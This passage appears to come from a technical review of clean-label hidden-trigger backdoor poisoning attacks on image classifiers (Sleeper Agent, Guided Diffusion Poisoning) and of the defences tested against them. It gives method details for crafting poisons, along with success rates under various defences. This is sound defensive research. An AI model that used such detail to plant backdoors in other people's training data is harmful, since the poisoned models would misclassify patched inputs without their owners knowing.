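In the tests so far, all the poisons came from the target class. Gradient matching does not require this, because an image with any label can push the weights in the direction the attacker wants. Souri and colleagues also let the attacker choose the images with the largest gradients from all ten CIFAR-10 classes. With 500 poisons, the attack succeeded 41.90% of the time, about half the rate for poisons from the target class alone. With 1,500 poisons, or 3% of the training set, it succeeded 66.51% of the time. Both figures are averages over 16 runs, with standard errors of about 7 percentage points.

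The loss of strength makes sense because a poison from the target class already has the label that the attacker wants the model to predict, so ordinary training on it raises that label's score. With a picture from another class, such as a ship or a horse, only the pixel changes can raise that score. The option is still useful to an attacker who can't obtain enough pictures of one class, and a victim who inspects only a suspected target class would miss some of the poisons.

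### Against the original attack

Souri and colleagues also compared Sleeper Agent with the original hidden-trigger attack and the label-consistent attack by Turner and colleagues. All three attacks used the same pairs of classes and poisoned 1% of the training images with an ε of 16, and the victim models were trained from scratch. Each model then classified 1,000 patched source images.

| Attack | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG11 | Average |
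|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original hidden-trigger attack | 3.50% | 3.76% | 5.02% | 4.09% |
| Label-consistent attack | 2.78% | 3.50% | 4.70% | 3.66% |
| Sleeper Agent | 78.84% | 75.96% | 86.60% | 80.47% |

The two older attacks had almost no effect, since their success rates of a few per cent are not much higher than ordinary errors would produce. Sleeper Agent's success rate was higher than in the main test for VGG11 (86.60% against 75.15%) and lower for ResNet-18 (78.84% against 85.27%). Differences this large are plausible when each average depends on a small random sample of class pairs.

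The comparison shows that Sleeper Agent, as a complete method, is more dangerous than the older attacks when the victim trains from scratch, but it is less informative about why. Sleeper Agent chose its base images and retrained its surrogate, and the older attacks did neither. The label-consistent attack was also at a disadvantage, because it normally shows its trigger in the poisons, and Souri and colleagues had to make the changes faint enough to stay within ε. Selection and retraining account for much of Sleeper Agent's advantage, because its success rate without them was only 33.95%. They can't account for all of it, because that rate is still far above 4%.

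### Reruns by other researchers

The most extensive rerun is in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack* (2023), which uses Sleeper Agent as the baseline for an improved version. The victim models trained from scratch for 160 epochs, twice as long as in the original tests, and each result is an average of 50 runs. The attacker could again change 1% of the training images, all from the target class. The tests covered CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

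| Dataset | ε | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 90.9% | 94.1% | 85.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 31.5% | 21.2% | 26.7% |
| SVHN | 16 | 92.3% | 91.6% | 86.2% |
| SVHN | 8 | 42.6% | 34.8% | 38.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 16 | 58.3% | 47.2% | 41.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 26.7% | 18.5% | 12.9% |

The CIFAR-10 results on ResNet-18 agree well with those of Souri and colleagues at both values of ε. The attack was clearly weaker on CIFAR-100, even though the poisoning budget of 1% of the 50,000 training images equaled the entire 500-image target class. The ResNet-18 victim misclassified only 58.3% of the patched images as intended.

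The 85.8% figure for VGG11 probably belongs to poisons made on VGG11 itself, although according to the paper's description of the experiments, all the poisons came from ResNet-18. Another table in the same paper gives 31.9% for poisons moved from ResNet-18 to VGG11, almost exactly what Souri and colleagues found. The ResNet-50 results have the same ambiguity, so they are weak evidence about how well the attack works on unfamiliar architectures.

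*Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack* also varied how the ResNet-18 victim trained on CIFAR-10:

| Victim's training method | Success rate of Sleeper Agent |
|---|---|
| Standard gradient descent (SGD) | 91.8% |
| Adam | 92.3% |
| Cutout, which blanks out a square in each training image | 97.8% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation, which seeks weights where small shifts barely raise the loss | 79.9% |
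| Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels | 69.7% |

None of these methods stopped the attack, and Cutout made it slightly stronger. Only mixup, which some researchers recommend as a defence, reduced success by more than 20 points.

The improved attack changes one step. Sleeper Agent computes the attacker's gradient a at the surrogate's weights θ. The new version first moves the weights a short distance ρ in the direction that raises the attacker's loss fastest, and computes the gradient there:

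a′ = ∇L_adv(θ + ρa/‖a‖)

The poisons then have to work on a model that is slightly worse for the attacker than the surrogate, which should make them less dependent on the surrogate's exact weights. With ρ at 0.05, success on CIFAR-10 rose from 90.9% to 98.1% at an ε of 16, and from 31.5% to 49.3% at an ε of 8. Against MobileNetV2, the success rate of poisons from ResNet-18 rose from 30.2% to only 37.6%.

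A second rerun, in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (2021), had a very different outcome. With no defence in place, the average success rate was 49.1% over 24 runs with Souri and colleagues' training settings, but the rate was 4.5% with the paper's own settings.

The paper gives the uncertainty on the 49.1% figure as ±38.3 and labels it a standard error. But the standard error for the mean of 24 success rates between 0% and 100% can't be much more than 10 points, so 38.3 must be the standard deviation. The standard error is then about 8 points, which makes the gap between 49.1% and Souri and colleagues' 85.27% too large to be explained by chance, and its cause is unclear.

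The fall to 4.5% came from a change in how the victim trained. The defenders' usual recipe for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 starts with a learning rate of 0.02, where Souri and colleagues used 0.1, and runs for 100 epochs instead of 80. It also uses a slightly different version of the network. *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* reports an accuracy of about 93% for this recipe on clean data, so a badly trained model does not explain the low success rate. The learning rate is one possible cause, since the successful 160-epoch rerun also started at 0.1, but nobody appears to have varied it alone. The high success rates on CIFAR-10 therefore hold for several training methods but not for every reasonable one.

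Even fewer tests use transformers. In *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, poisons made on ResNet-18 succeeded 24.7% of the time against a pretrained vision transformer. The rates were only a little higher for MobileNetV2 (30.2%) and VGG11 (31.9%), so the change of architecture from ResNet-18 may explain most of the weakness. An attacker who made the poisons on a transformer might do much better, as the original attack did on some frozen transformers.

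No one appears to have published a rerun of Sleeper Agent in 2025 or 2026 that trained the victim from scratch, whether on a transformer or with a current training recipe. In the 2026 comparison by Dao and colleagues, the victims started from a pretrained network.

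## Guided Diffusion Poisoning: generating better starting images

Sleeper Agent weakens quickly as the number of poisons falls, so an attacker who can place only a few images needs each one to have more effect. Choosing better base images helps, but Sleeper Agent can choose only from existing photographs.

Souri, Bansal and colleagues (2024), several of whom had worked on Sleeper Agent, introduced Guided Diffusion Poisoning in *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion*. The method generates new base images of the target class instead of using existing ones. These images are already close to strong poisons, and the method then perturbs them in the usual way.

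### How a diffusion model makes a picture

A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise. During its training, a computer mixes random noise n into a clean picture x₀:

x_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1 − α_t) · n

The number α_t sets the mixture. Near 1, the result is almost all picture, and near 0 it is almost all noise. A network learns to estimate n from x_t. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise and repeats two operations. It estimates the noise and uses the estimate n̂ to predict the finished picture,

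x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · n̂) / √α_t

and then mixes a little less noise back into this prediction. After many steps, no noise remains.

A user can steer the process without retraining the generator. Bansal, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models*, do this by adding a term to the noise estimate at every step:

n̂ = n_θ(x_t) + s · ∇L(x̂₀)

Here n_θ is the network's own estimate, L is any loss the user wants to reduce, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the noisy picture, and s is the strength of the guidance. The method computes the loss on the predicted clean picture because ordinary classifiers are trained on clean images and give poor guidance on noisy ones.

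Suppose α_t is 0.64, so √α_t is 0.8 and √(1 − α_t) is 0.6, and one pixel of the noisy picture has value 1.0. If the network estimates the noise there at 0.9, the predicted clean value is (1.0 − 0.54)/0.8 = 0.575. If a brighter pixel would raise the loss, the guidance term is positive. With a term of 0.05, the noise estimate rises to 0.95 and the predicted value falls to about 0.54, making the pixel darker and lowering the loss.

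### The three steps of the attack

1. Generate base images with two kinds of guidance. A classification loss steers the picture towards the target class, and a weak poisoning loss steers it towards images that would help the attacker.
2. Perturb the generated images with Sleeper Agent's gradient-matching objective, keeping every pixel within ε of the generated image.
3. Rank the finished poisons by their poisoning loss, keep the best ones up to the budget, and discard the rest. The chosen poisons replace randomly selected clean images of the target class.

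For CIFAR-10, Souri and colleagues used a public diffusion model and computed the classification loss with a pretrained ResNet-18. For ImageNet, they used a public diffusion model that came with a classifier to guide it.

In Sleeper Agent, the pixel limit ε keeps each poison close to a real photograph. Guided Diffusion Poisoning applies the limit to a generated base image, which need not be close to any photograph, so the attacker can choose its composition and colours freely beforehand. At equal ε, the attacker therefore has more freedom over the final image than in Sleeper Agent. In practice, this makes the poisons little easier to detect, because someone who inspects scraped images has no originals to compare them with.

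### Why the poisoning guidance must be weak

No pixel limit applies during generation, so strong guidance could turn a generated French bulldog into something like a warplane with a patch on it. That picture would be a powerful poison, but it would have the wrong label and might show the trigger. Souri and colleagues therefore keep the poisoning guidance very weak and leave most of the poisoning to the second step, where ε limits the changes.

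Bansal and colleagues found that strong guidance in general can push an image away from realistic pictures faster than the noise-removing network can correct it. For some complex losses, no guidance strength gave an image that was both realistic and close to what they wanted. To fix this, they added noise back after each step and repeated the step, which multiplies the computation. When they steered with CLIP, they did this eight times per step.

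The poisoning loss can leave visible effects even at low strength. When Souri and colleagues generated base images for an attack on one chosen photograph, the images still showed the right class but took on colours similar to the photograph's. In a backdoor attack, the guidance comes from patched source images, so the generated images might pick up their colours.

### One score for each image

Sleeper Agent averages the gradients of all the poisons and compares the average with the attacker's gradient a. Guided Diffusion Poisoning compares each poison's gradient gᵢ with a separately and averages the results:

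O = 1 − (1/N) Σᵢ cos(gᵢ, a)

An example with two weights and two poisons shows the difference. Let a be (3, 4), and let the poisons' gradients be (7, 1) and (−1, 7). Their average equals a, so Sleeper Agent's objective is already 0 and minimizing it changes neither image. But each gradient is 45 degrees away from a, so the per-image objective is about 0.29 and both images can still improve.

This matters when the attacker later discards some of the images. If the attacker drops the second poison, the first poison's gradient still points 45 degrees away from the attacker's gradient. A poison that matches the attacker's gradient by itself remains useful whichever others the attacker keeps, and its own loss is a sensible score for the ranking in step 3. Souri and colleagues report that the change also improved image quality, but they give no figures.

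### Results with 25 and 50 poisons

The main tests used a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, an ε of 16, an 8 by 8 patch and a surrogate with the same architecture. Each figure is the average of ten trials with random pairs of classes.

| Attack | 25 poisons | 50 poisons |
|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent attack | 0.85% | 0.98% |
| Original hidden-trigger attack | 1.09% | 1.27% |
| Sleeper Agent | 13.44% | 29.11% |
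| Guided Diffusion Poisoning | 35.28% | 47.71% |

With 25 poisons (0.5% of the target class), the generated images outperformed 50 ordinary Sleeper Agent poisons. With 50 poisons, they came close to the 49.76% that the Sleeper Agent paper reports for 100. At this scale, generating the base images roughly halves the number of poisons the attacker needs.

The poisoned models were about as accurate on clean images as the unpoisoned models (92.15% compared with 91.96%), and both scored 92.36% on the target class.

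Souri and colleagues give no standard errors for these results. In the Sleeper Agent paper, the standard error with 50 poisons was 4.1 percentage points. If that figure comes from 24 runs, as in that paper's main test, the standard error for ten runs would be about 6 points, and the 18.6-point gap between the last two rows would be about twice its standard error. That alone is modest evidence, but generated images did better in every backdoor comparison in the guided diffusion paper, so the direction of the effect is fairly certain.

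The cause of the gain is less clear, because Guided Diffusion Poisoning differs from Sleeper Agent in two ways. It generates its base images, and it makes more poisons than it needs and keeps the best. A fairer test would let Sleeper Agent make the same surplus from ordinary photographs and filter it the same way. The published comparisons don't include this test, so some of the gain may come from the filtering.

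### Smaller changes

Generated images also helped under tighter pixel limits, again with 50 poisons:

| ε | Sleeper Agent | Guided Diffusion Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.91% | 12.89% |
| 12 | 13.58% | 25.58% |
| 16 | 29.11% | 47.71% |

The attack with generated images at an ε of 12 was almost as successful as Sleeper Agent at 16, so an attacker could use the better starting images to make fainter changes. But halving ε from 16 to 8 cut the success rate by 73%, nearly the same proportion as for Sleeper Agent (76%). If the generated images were already very close to strong poisons, a small perturbation should have been enough to make them effective. Most of the effect apparently comes from the perturbation. Testing the generated images without it would show how much they contribute.

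### Other networks and ImageNet

In the black-box tests, the attacker made the poisons on a ResNet-18 and the victim used another architecture.

| Victim | Sleeper Agent, 25 poisons | Generated bases, 25 poisons | Sleeper Agent, 50 poisons | Generated bases, 50 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 11.32% | 26.16% | 15.74% | 39.64% |
| MobileNetV2 | 5.52% | 10.74% | 9.20% | 13.24% |
| VGG11 | 7.71% | 9.77% | 11.20% | 12.62% |

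Souri and colleagues report averages of 12.38% and 21.38% for 50 poisons, but their individual results average 12.05% and 21.83%. Nearly all of the improvement comes from ResNet-34, a deeper version of the attacker's own network. Against MobileNetV2 and VGG11, generated images raised the average with 50 poisons by less than 3 percentage points, so they barely help an attacker who guesses the wrong kind of network.

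Using several surrogates did not solve this, even though the victim's architecture was always among them. With two copies each of ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 and VGG11, attacks using 50 generated poisons succeeded 19.37% of the time on average, compared with 14.16% for Sleeper Agent. Success against ResNet-18 was 24.16%, about half the rate when the attacker prepared for that network alone. The same kind of ensemble had worked well when Sleeper Agent had 500 poisons, so 50 may be too few to carry a pattern that suits three architectures at once.

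On ImageNet, 100 poisons with an ε of 16 and a 30 by 30 patch raised the attack's success rate from 3.5% to 14.0%. These poisons made up about 0.008% of the training set, or roughly 8% of the target class. A 14% success rate might still be useful to an attacker who can try many patched images, but the backdoor would not be dependable.

### Rescuing the original attack

Souri and colleagues also tested the original hidden-trigger attack with generated base images. The victim fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, following Saha and colleagues' procedure, and the attacker used 50 poisons with an ε of 16. The attack's success rate rose from 1.54% with ordinary base images to 17.58% with generated ones.

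That is about the same as the 18% that Schwarzschild and colleagues measured for the original attack on a frozen ResNet-18 with 800 poisons, though the two set-ups may differ in other ways. Sleeper Agent's loss guided the generation of these base images, whereas the original attack uses feature distances. Images generated for one objective can therefore help an attack that uses another, although this attack still failed on more than four in five patched images. The images probably help because pictures that share something with patched source images do well on both objectives.

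### Do people agree with the labels?

A generated image has no photographer or original caption that could confirm its label, so Souri and colleagues asked people to sort images into the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They used 500 natural images and 500 generated base images, with 50 per class in each group, and the annotators did not know which were which. The annotators chose the intended class for 96.8% of the generated images and 93% of the natural ones.

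The higher score for generated images is unsurprising because the classification loss favours pictures that clearly look like their class, while many CIFAR-10 photographs are small, blurred or oddly framed. The result is good evidence that the weak poisoning guidance did not change what the pictures showed.

But the annotators saw the base images before the attacker perturbed them, and an ε of 16 can add visible texture. They also had to name the object, not judge whether the picture looked artificial or tampered with. Someone screening a dataset for synthetic pictures might remove a generated bulldog even if a labeler accepted it as a bulldog.

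### The cost, and attempts to avoid it

Guided Diffusion Poisoning needs a diffusion model trained on the same kind of data as the victim's. Souri and colleagues could download such models for both of their datasets, but an attacker whose victim has a private or unusual dataset would first have to collect most of a similar dataset and train a generator on it. Generation is also slow because every step needs gradients from the classifier and the poisoning loss, and the attacker discards many of the finished poisons. Even so, Souri and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single graphics card.

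Souri and colleagues list these limitations as open problems. They suggest replacing the specialised generator with a general text-to-image model and suitable prompts, or finding equally good base images without diffusion. A more reliable search might also make the filtering unnecessary. No later hidden-trigger attack appears to have overcome these limitations while keeping the same low budget against networks trained from scratch.

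Dao and colleagues' work on physical triggers comes closest, and it needs no generator. In a face-recognition test with sunglasses as the trigger, they poisoned 5% of the target person's photographs, probably fewer than 20 images. With an ε of 16, the attack succeeded 85.0% to 99.4% of the time across five pairs of people. However, the victim models started from a network pretrained on faces, and sunglasses cover much of what identifies a face. With a tennis ball as the trigger on photographs of cats, the attack succeeded only 5.3% to 13.4% of the time at the same poisoning rate.

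Other attacks avoid a generator by solving a different problem. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, construct images directly from the gradient they want the victim to compute. Their attack aims to ruin the model's overall accuracy, and the attacker sees the victim's current weights and supplies new poisons at every training step. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes a backdoor attack that needs no data, surrogate model or optimisation. It reached 95.72% on CIFAR-10 with 20 correctly labelled poisons and a maximum pixel change of 10, but the poisons contain the trigger, a faint checkerboard pattern.

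## Defences tested against poisons that contain no trigger

A defender can check the training images, change how the model trains, examine the finished model, or screen the images it receives in use. Keeping the trigger out of the training data defeats a search of the training images for a repeated pattern. Other defences may still work, because the poisons still have to change the model, the finished model still responds to the patch, and the attacker must eventually show it the patch.

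### Looking for unusual training images

A filter can look for hidden-trigger poisons by comparing the images' features, whereas checking the labels by eye will not expose them. Saha and colleagues tested one such filter, spectral signatures (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018), on the original hidden-trigger attack.

The defender computes the features of every training image in one class and finds the direction v in which they vary most. If μ is the average of the features, each image x gets the score

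score(x) = ((f(x) − μ) · v)²

The defender removes the images with the highest scores and trains a new model on the rest. This works if the difference between the poisons and the clean images accounts for most of the variation in the class. BadNets poisons often differ this much because they are pictures of another class with a false label.

Suppose a class has eight clean images and two poisons, and the network computes two features. For the clean images, the first feature is −4, −3, −2, −1, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second is always 0. If both poisons are at (0, 10), most of the variation is in the second feature, where the average is 2. The poisons score 64 and the clean images score 4, so the filter removes the poisons first. If the poisons are at (0, 2), most of the variation is in the first feature. The poisons then have the lowest score, 0, and the filter removes the clean images at −4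 and 4 first.

Saha and colleagues ran the filter on their ten random pairs of ImageNet classes, with 800 clean images and 100 poisons in each target class. They made the task easier by assuming the defender knew which class contained the poisons. For each pair, the filter removed the 135 highest-scoring images. In eight of the ten pairs, all 135 were clean. In the other two, the filter removed 55 and 8 of the 100 poisons.

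A random choice of 135 images would include 15 poisons on average, so the filter did worse than chance in nine of the ten pairs. Saha and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of separation between poisons and clean images. But the below-chance results suggest that the poisons were more typical of their class than the clean images were in the direction the filter examined, as in the second half of the example.

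Even removing 55 of the 100 poisons, the best of these results, might not have stopped the attack. That left 45 poisons, and 50 had been enough to make the model misclassify about 40% of patched images.

A check that Saha and colleagues did not test might suit this attack better. A defender with some trusted photographs could train a last layer on them alone and look for training images whose predicted class differs from their label, much as Turner and colleagues did to find false labels. The poisons have features close to those of patched source images, and a clean model assigned 98.7% of those patched images to the source class. The check should therefore flag many of the poisons as mislabelled, although their labels look correct to a person. The defender would have to use the same feature extractor as the attacker, but the attack already depends on the defender doing so.

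### Nine defences against Sleeper Agent

Souri and colleagues tested nine defences against Sleeper Agent and seven of the same defences against Guided Diffusion Poisoning. The victim was always a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and ε was 16. They used 500 poisons from Sleeper Agent but only 50 from Guided Diffusion Poisoning. The attacker did not adapt the poisons to any defence.

| Defence | What it examines or changes | Sleeper Agent: attack success | Sleeper Agent: clean accuracy | Guided Diffusion: attack success | Guided Diffusion: clean accuracy |
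|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.27% | 92.31% | 47.71% | 92.15% |
| Spectral signatures | Training images | 37.17% | 89.94% | 16.21% | 90.13% |
| Activation clustering | Training images | 15.17% | 72.38% | – | – |
| Differentially private training | Training process | 13.14% | 70.00% | 27.65% | 91.47% |
| Mixup | Training process | 69.75% | 91.32% | 24.40% | 91.66% |
| Adversarial training | Training process | 52.83% | 88.63% | – | – |
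| Anti-backdoor learning | Training process | 70.72% | 87.53% | 27.56% | 89.95% |
| Neuron pruning | Finished model | 51.03% | 80.05% | 29.89% | 82.52% |
| Neural Cleanse | Finished model | 85.27% | 92.31% | 47.71% | 92.15% |
| STRIP | Test input | 62.68% | 92.23% | 39.21% | 91.96% |

The Sleeper Agent figures for anti-backdoor learning and neuron pruning come from the mildest settings that Souri and colleagues tried.

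Spectral signatures worked much better here than against the original attack. The defender trained one network on the poisoned data, removed the images the filter flagged, and trained a second network from scratch on the rest. This cut the attack's success rate by more than half but also lowered clean accuracy by 2.4 points.

The difference may arise because a network trained from scratch learns its features partly from the poisons. If it learns a feature that the poisons share, that feature may also make them stand out from clean images. Abbasi and colleagues write that clean-label and feature-collision poisons defeat ordinary spectral filters because they lie in or near the region that normal data occupies. That description fits the original attack well, but it fits Sleeper Agent less well.

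After filtering, the attack still had a success rate of 37.17%, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. A standard error that large suggests filtering worked far better for some pairs of classes than for others.

Activation clustering also uses the features of a trained network, but it sorts the images into clusters and discards those that look anomalous. It does not fix the number of images to remove in advance. It reduced the attack's success rate to 15.17%, but clean accuracy fell by 20 points, probably because it discarded many clean images along with the poisons.

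### Changing how the model trains

Differentially private training limits how much any one image can influence the model. At each step, the defender shortens long gradients to a fixed maximum length and adds random noise. If the maximum is 1, the gradient (4, 3), of length 5, becomes (0.8, 0.6). This removes much of the benefit that Sleeper Agent gets from choosing base images with large gradients, and the method does not depend on what the poisons contain. It gave the lowest attack success rate in the table for Sleeper Agent, 13.14%, but the model learned useful detail more slowly, and its clean accuracy dropped to 70.00%.

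Mixup reduces accuracy far less. It blends pairs of training images, which weakens the changes in a poisoned image. It lowered Sleeper Agent's success only to 69.75%, almost the same figure as in the later rerun by *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*.

In adversarial training, the defender alters each training image before every step in the way that most increases the model's loss. The model learns to ignore small pixel changes, which should include those in the poisons. Souri and colleagues let the defender change pixel values by up to 4, a quarter of the attacker's limit. The attack still succeeded on about half of the patched images. A larger limit for the defender might have weakened the attack further, but would probably have reduced accuracy by more than the 3.7 points already lost.

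Anti-backdoor learning is closer to a search for the trigger. The defender picks out the training images with the smallest losses, then trains the model to do worse on them ("unlearning"). This suits an ordinary backdoor because a model tends to learn a simple, repeated patch faster than it learns real objects. Sleeper Agent's poisons contain no such patch, and the attacker chooses base images that are hard for the surrogate to classify, so the poisons are unlikely to have the smallest losses.

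The upper half of this table shows that more unlearning had little effect on the backdoor but did a lot of damage to the model. The lower half gives the results for neuron pruning, which the defender applies after training.

| Defence | Setting | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-backdoor learning | 5 epochs of unlearning | 70.72% | 87.53% |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 10 epochs | 68.35% | 86.85% |
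| Anti-backdoor learning | 15 epochs | 64.11% | 82.34% |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 20 epochs | 59.51% | 64.55% |
| Neuron pruning | Threshold 0.05 | 51.03% | 80.05% |
| Neuron pruning | Threshold 0.10 | 27.87% | 71.75% |
| Neuron pruning | Threshold 0.15 | 17.77% | 50.47% |
| Neuron pruning | Threshold 0.20 | 3.35% | 16.56% |

An ordinary change to the training recipe may matter more than any of these defences. *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* reports one recipe under which Sleeper Agent had a 4.5% success rate without any defence. A low success rate is therefore good evidence for a defence only if the attack works against undefended models trained the same way.

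### Examining the finished model and its inputs

Neuron pruning removes the neurons whose behaviour changes most when the defender slightly disturbs the network's weights, which are supposed to be the ones that carry the backdoor. The method does not use the poisons, so it does not matter whether they show the trigger. But with Sleeper Agent, the neurons that carry the backdoor seem to be useful for ordinary pictures too. Even the mildest pruning lowered accuracy by 12 points and left the attack with more than half of its original success rate. The strongest setting nearly removed the backdoor, but accuracy fell to 16.56%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

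Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model. For each class, the defender searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign clean pictures to that class. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, it is probably the target of a backdoor. The defender gives each class an anomaly score based on how far its patch size lies from the median, and flags any class that scores above 2. In the Sleeper Agent tests, the target class never reached that score, so the attack's success rate did not change. *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) also reports that Neural Cleanse had no effect on Sleeper Agent.

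The finished model does respond to a small patch, but Neural Cleanse probably misses it because it normally looks for a patch that works on pictures of every class, while the attacker makes the poisons for only one source class. A defender could search each pair of source and target classes separately, though with ten classes that would take 90 searches instead of ten. Souri and colleagues do not report trying this.

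STRIP screens pictures after deployment, when the attacker has to reveal the trigger. The defender blends each incoming picture with several others and runs the model on the blends. The predictions vary for an ordinary picture, but a strong trigger may keep producing the target class, so the defender rejects pictures whose predictions vary too little.

Souri and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if STRIP missed the patched picture and the model assigned it to the target class. By this measure, success fell from 85.27% to 62.68%, so STRIP caught about a quarter of the pictures that would otherwise have fooled the model. It may miss the rest because blending also covers the source object. For example, a trigger that works only on trucks may lose its effect when a blended-in frog partly hides the truck, and the model's predictions then vary as they would for a clean picture.

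### Does Guided Diffusion Poisoning bypass every defence?

Souri and colleagues write in their paper on Guided Diffusion Poisoning that their attacks bypass all seven defences they tested. The results support this only in the weak sense that some patched images still fooled the model under each defence. Every defence except Neural Cleanse had some effect.

Spectral signatures cut the success rate from 47.71% to 16.21% and lowered accuracy by about two points. Mixup almost halved the success rate and lowered accuracy by half a point. Without a defence, 50 ordinary Sleeper Agent poisons succeed 29.11% of the time, so either defence more than cancels the advantage of generating the base images.

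Mixup was also much more useful here than against Sleeper Agent, where it reduced the attack's success by less than a fifth. The smaller number of poisons may explain this. With 500 poisons, the attack can lose some strength without failing on many images. With 50, it already fails about half the time, and a moderate disturbance may be enough for the model to classify many more images correctly.

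Souri and colleagues adjusted the defences to keep clean accuracy high. This is reasonable, because few users would accept a model that gets 20% more of its answers wrong, but it also makes the defences look weaker. Differentially private training shows how much the setting matters. In the Sleeper Agent tests, it reduced attack success to 13.14% and accuracy to 70.00%. A milder version in the later tests left accuracy at 91.47% and attack success at 27.65%. Testing a range of settings against the same attack would show whether there is a good compromise between these results, but neither paper reports such a test for this defence.

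The paper gives no standard errors for these tests, and the undefended figure is an average of only ten trials. Mixup, differentially private training, anti-backdoor learning and pruning all gave results between 24% and 30%, so the differences between them may be chance. The effect of spectral signatures is large enough to take seriously. Souri and colleagues did not report combining spectral signatures with mixup, which would be easy because spectral signatures clean the data while mixup changes the training.

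### Dropping isolated images during training

Two defences from 2022 did better against Sleeper Agent. Both exploit weaknesses in gradient matching and don't need any sign of the trigger. The first is EPIC, from *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022).

Yang and colleagues tried different combinations of the 500 poisons in *Witches' Brew*, the gradient-matching attack on a single photograph. They found that when the network trained from scratch, the attack needed only about 8% of them, which they call the effective poisons. Filtering out the images with the highest loss or the lowest confidence did not remove the effective poisons without also removing many clean images.

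But the effective poisons did have unusual gradients. Each one starts as a different photograph and moves towards the attacker's gradient along its own path. After a few epochs, and before the backdoor or misclassification takes hold, its gradient resembles neither those of its class nor those of the other effective poisons. EPIC removes such isolated images as follows:

1. Train the network normally for a few epochs.
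2. Compute a gradient for each training image. To save time, use only the gradient with respect to the input of the last layer.
3. In each class, choose a set of medoids, which are images whose gradients best represent those of the whole class.
4. Assign every image to the medoid with the nearest gradient, and drop any medoid that has no image but itself.
5. Train for a few more epochs and repeat from step 2.

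Suppose each gradient is a single number, and the six images of a class have gradients 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 3.0, 3.1 and 5.0. With three medoids, the best choice is 1.1, one of the two images near 3, and 5.0. The image at 5.0 represents only itself, so EPIC drops it. If the defender chose five medoids, some ordinary images would also end up alone. A larger share of medoids therefore removes more poisons but lowers accuracy more.

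Yang and colleagues made 20 sets of Sleeper Agent poisons with an ε of 16 and tested each model on 1,000 patched images. Over 200 epochs of training, EPIC reduced the attack's average success rate from 78.54% to 11.55%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 94.42% to 88.28%.

Yang and colleagues discuss an adaptive attacker but did not test one. To get past EPIC, the attacker would need effective poisons whose gradients stay close together during training. They expect that optimising for this would take too much computation and weaken the poisons, but leave open whether choosing better base images could produce such poisons.

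Guided Diffusion Poisoning separately matches each poison's gradient to the attacker's, which should make the poisons more alike. If the similarity lasts through training, the poisons could form their own cluster, and EPIC would keep them. The seven defences in the guided diffusion paper did not include EPIC.

### Adding noise that does little harm

The second defence, Friendly Noise, is by the same three researchers and changes every training image instead of removing some. Liu and colleagues argue that a poison matches the attacker's gradient only at carefully chosen pixel values, so even small changes should disrupt the match. Random noise can disrupt it, but the amount needed to stop the attack also makes the model less accurate.

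They therefore begin with noise that the model hardly notices. After five epochs of training, the defender looks for the largest change n to each image x that leaves the model's output nearly the same:

minimise D(F(x + n), F(x)) − λ‖n‖ subject to ‖n‖∞ ≤ 16

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two sets of class probabilities, and λ sets how strongly the defender favours larger changes. The resulting noise is stronger in parts of the picture where the model tolerates changes. The defender keeps this noise fixed for the rest of training and adds fresh random noise at every step, also with a strength of 16.

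Liu and colleagues compared three kinds of random noise with EPIC, using 24 sets of Sleeper Agent poisons and 40 epochs of training:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.48% | 91.56% |
| EPIC, 10% of images as medoids | 23.93% | 89.56% |
| EPIC, 20% of images as medoids | 9.10% | 86.21% |
| Friendly Noise, each pixel value moved by exactly 16 up or down | 21.52% | 89.76% |
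| Friendly Noise, Gaussian | 22.99% | 89.87% |
| Friendly Noise, uniform between −16 and 16 | 34.53% | 90.36% |

The best version of Friendly Noise and the milder version of EPIC each cut the attack's success rate by around 60 percentage points and lowered accuracy by about two points. In the tests by Souri and colleagues, spectral signatures lowered accuracy by about the same amount but left the success rate at 37.17%. The stronger version of EPIC gave the lowest success rate of any defence that kept accuracy above 80%.

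None of these methods removed the backdoor completely. In another comparison, Friendly Noise reduced Sleeper Agent's success rate from 91.72% to 31.20%, though the undefended models there had a higher clean accuracy of 93.36%.

### An attacker who prepares for the noise

Liu and colleagues also tested attacks adapted to their defence. Sleeper Agent already applies data augmentation while making the poisons. In one test, the attacker added random noise to that augmentation. In another, the attacker also added friendly noise from earlier training runs.

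| What the attacker prepared for | Success without the defence | Success with the defence | Clean accuracy with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither kind of noise | 83.48% | 21.52% | 89.76% |
| Random noise | 80.25% | 31.05% | 89.69% |
| Random and friendly noise | 79.08% | 30.50% | 88.42% |

With the defence in place, both adapted attacks succeeded about nine percentage points more often than the original, a relative increase of more than 40%. The paper nevertheless concludes that adaptive attacks cannot succeed, because the differences are within the margin of error.

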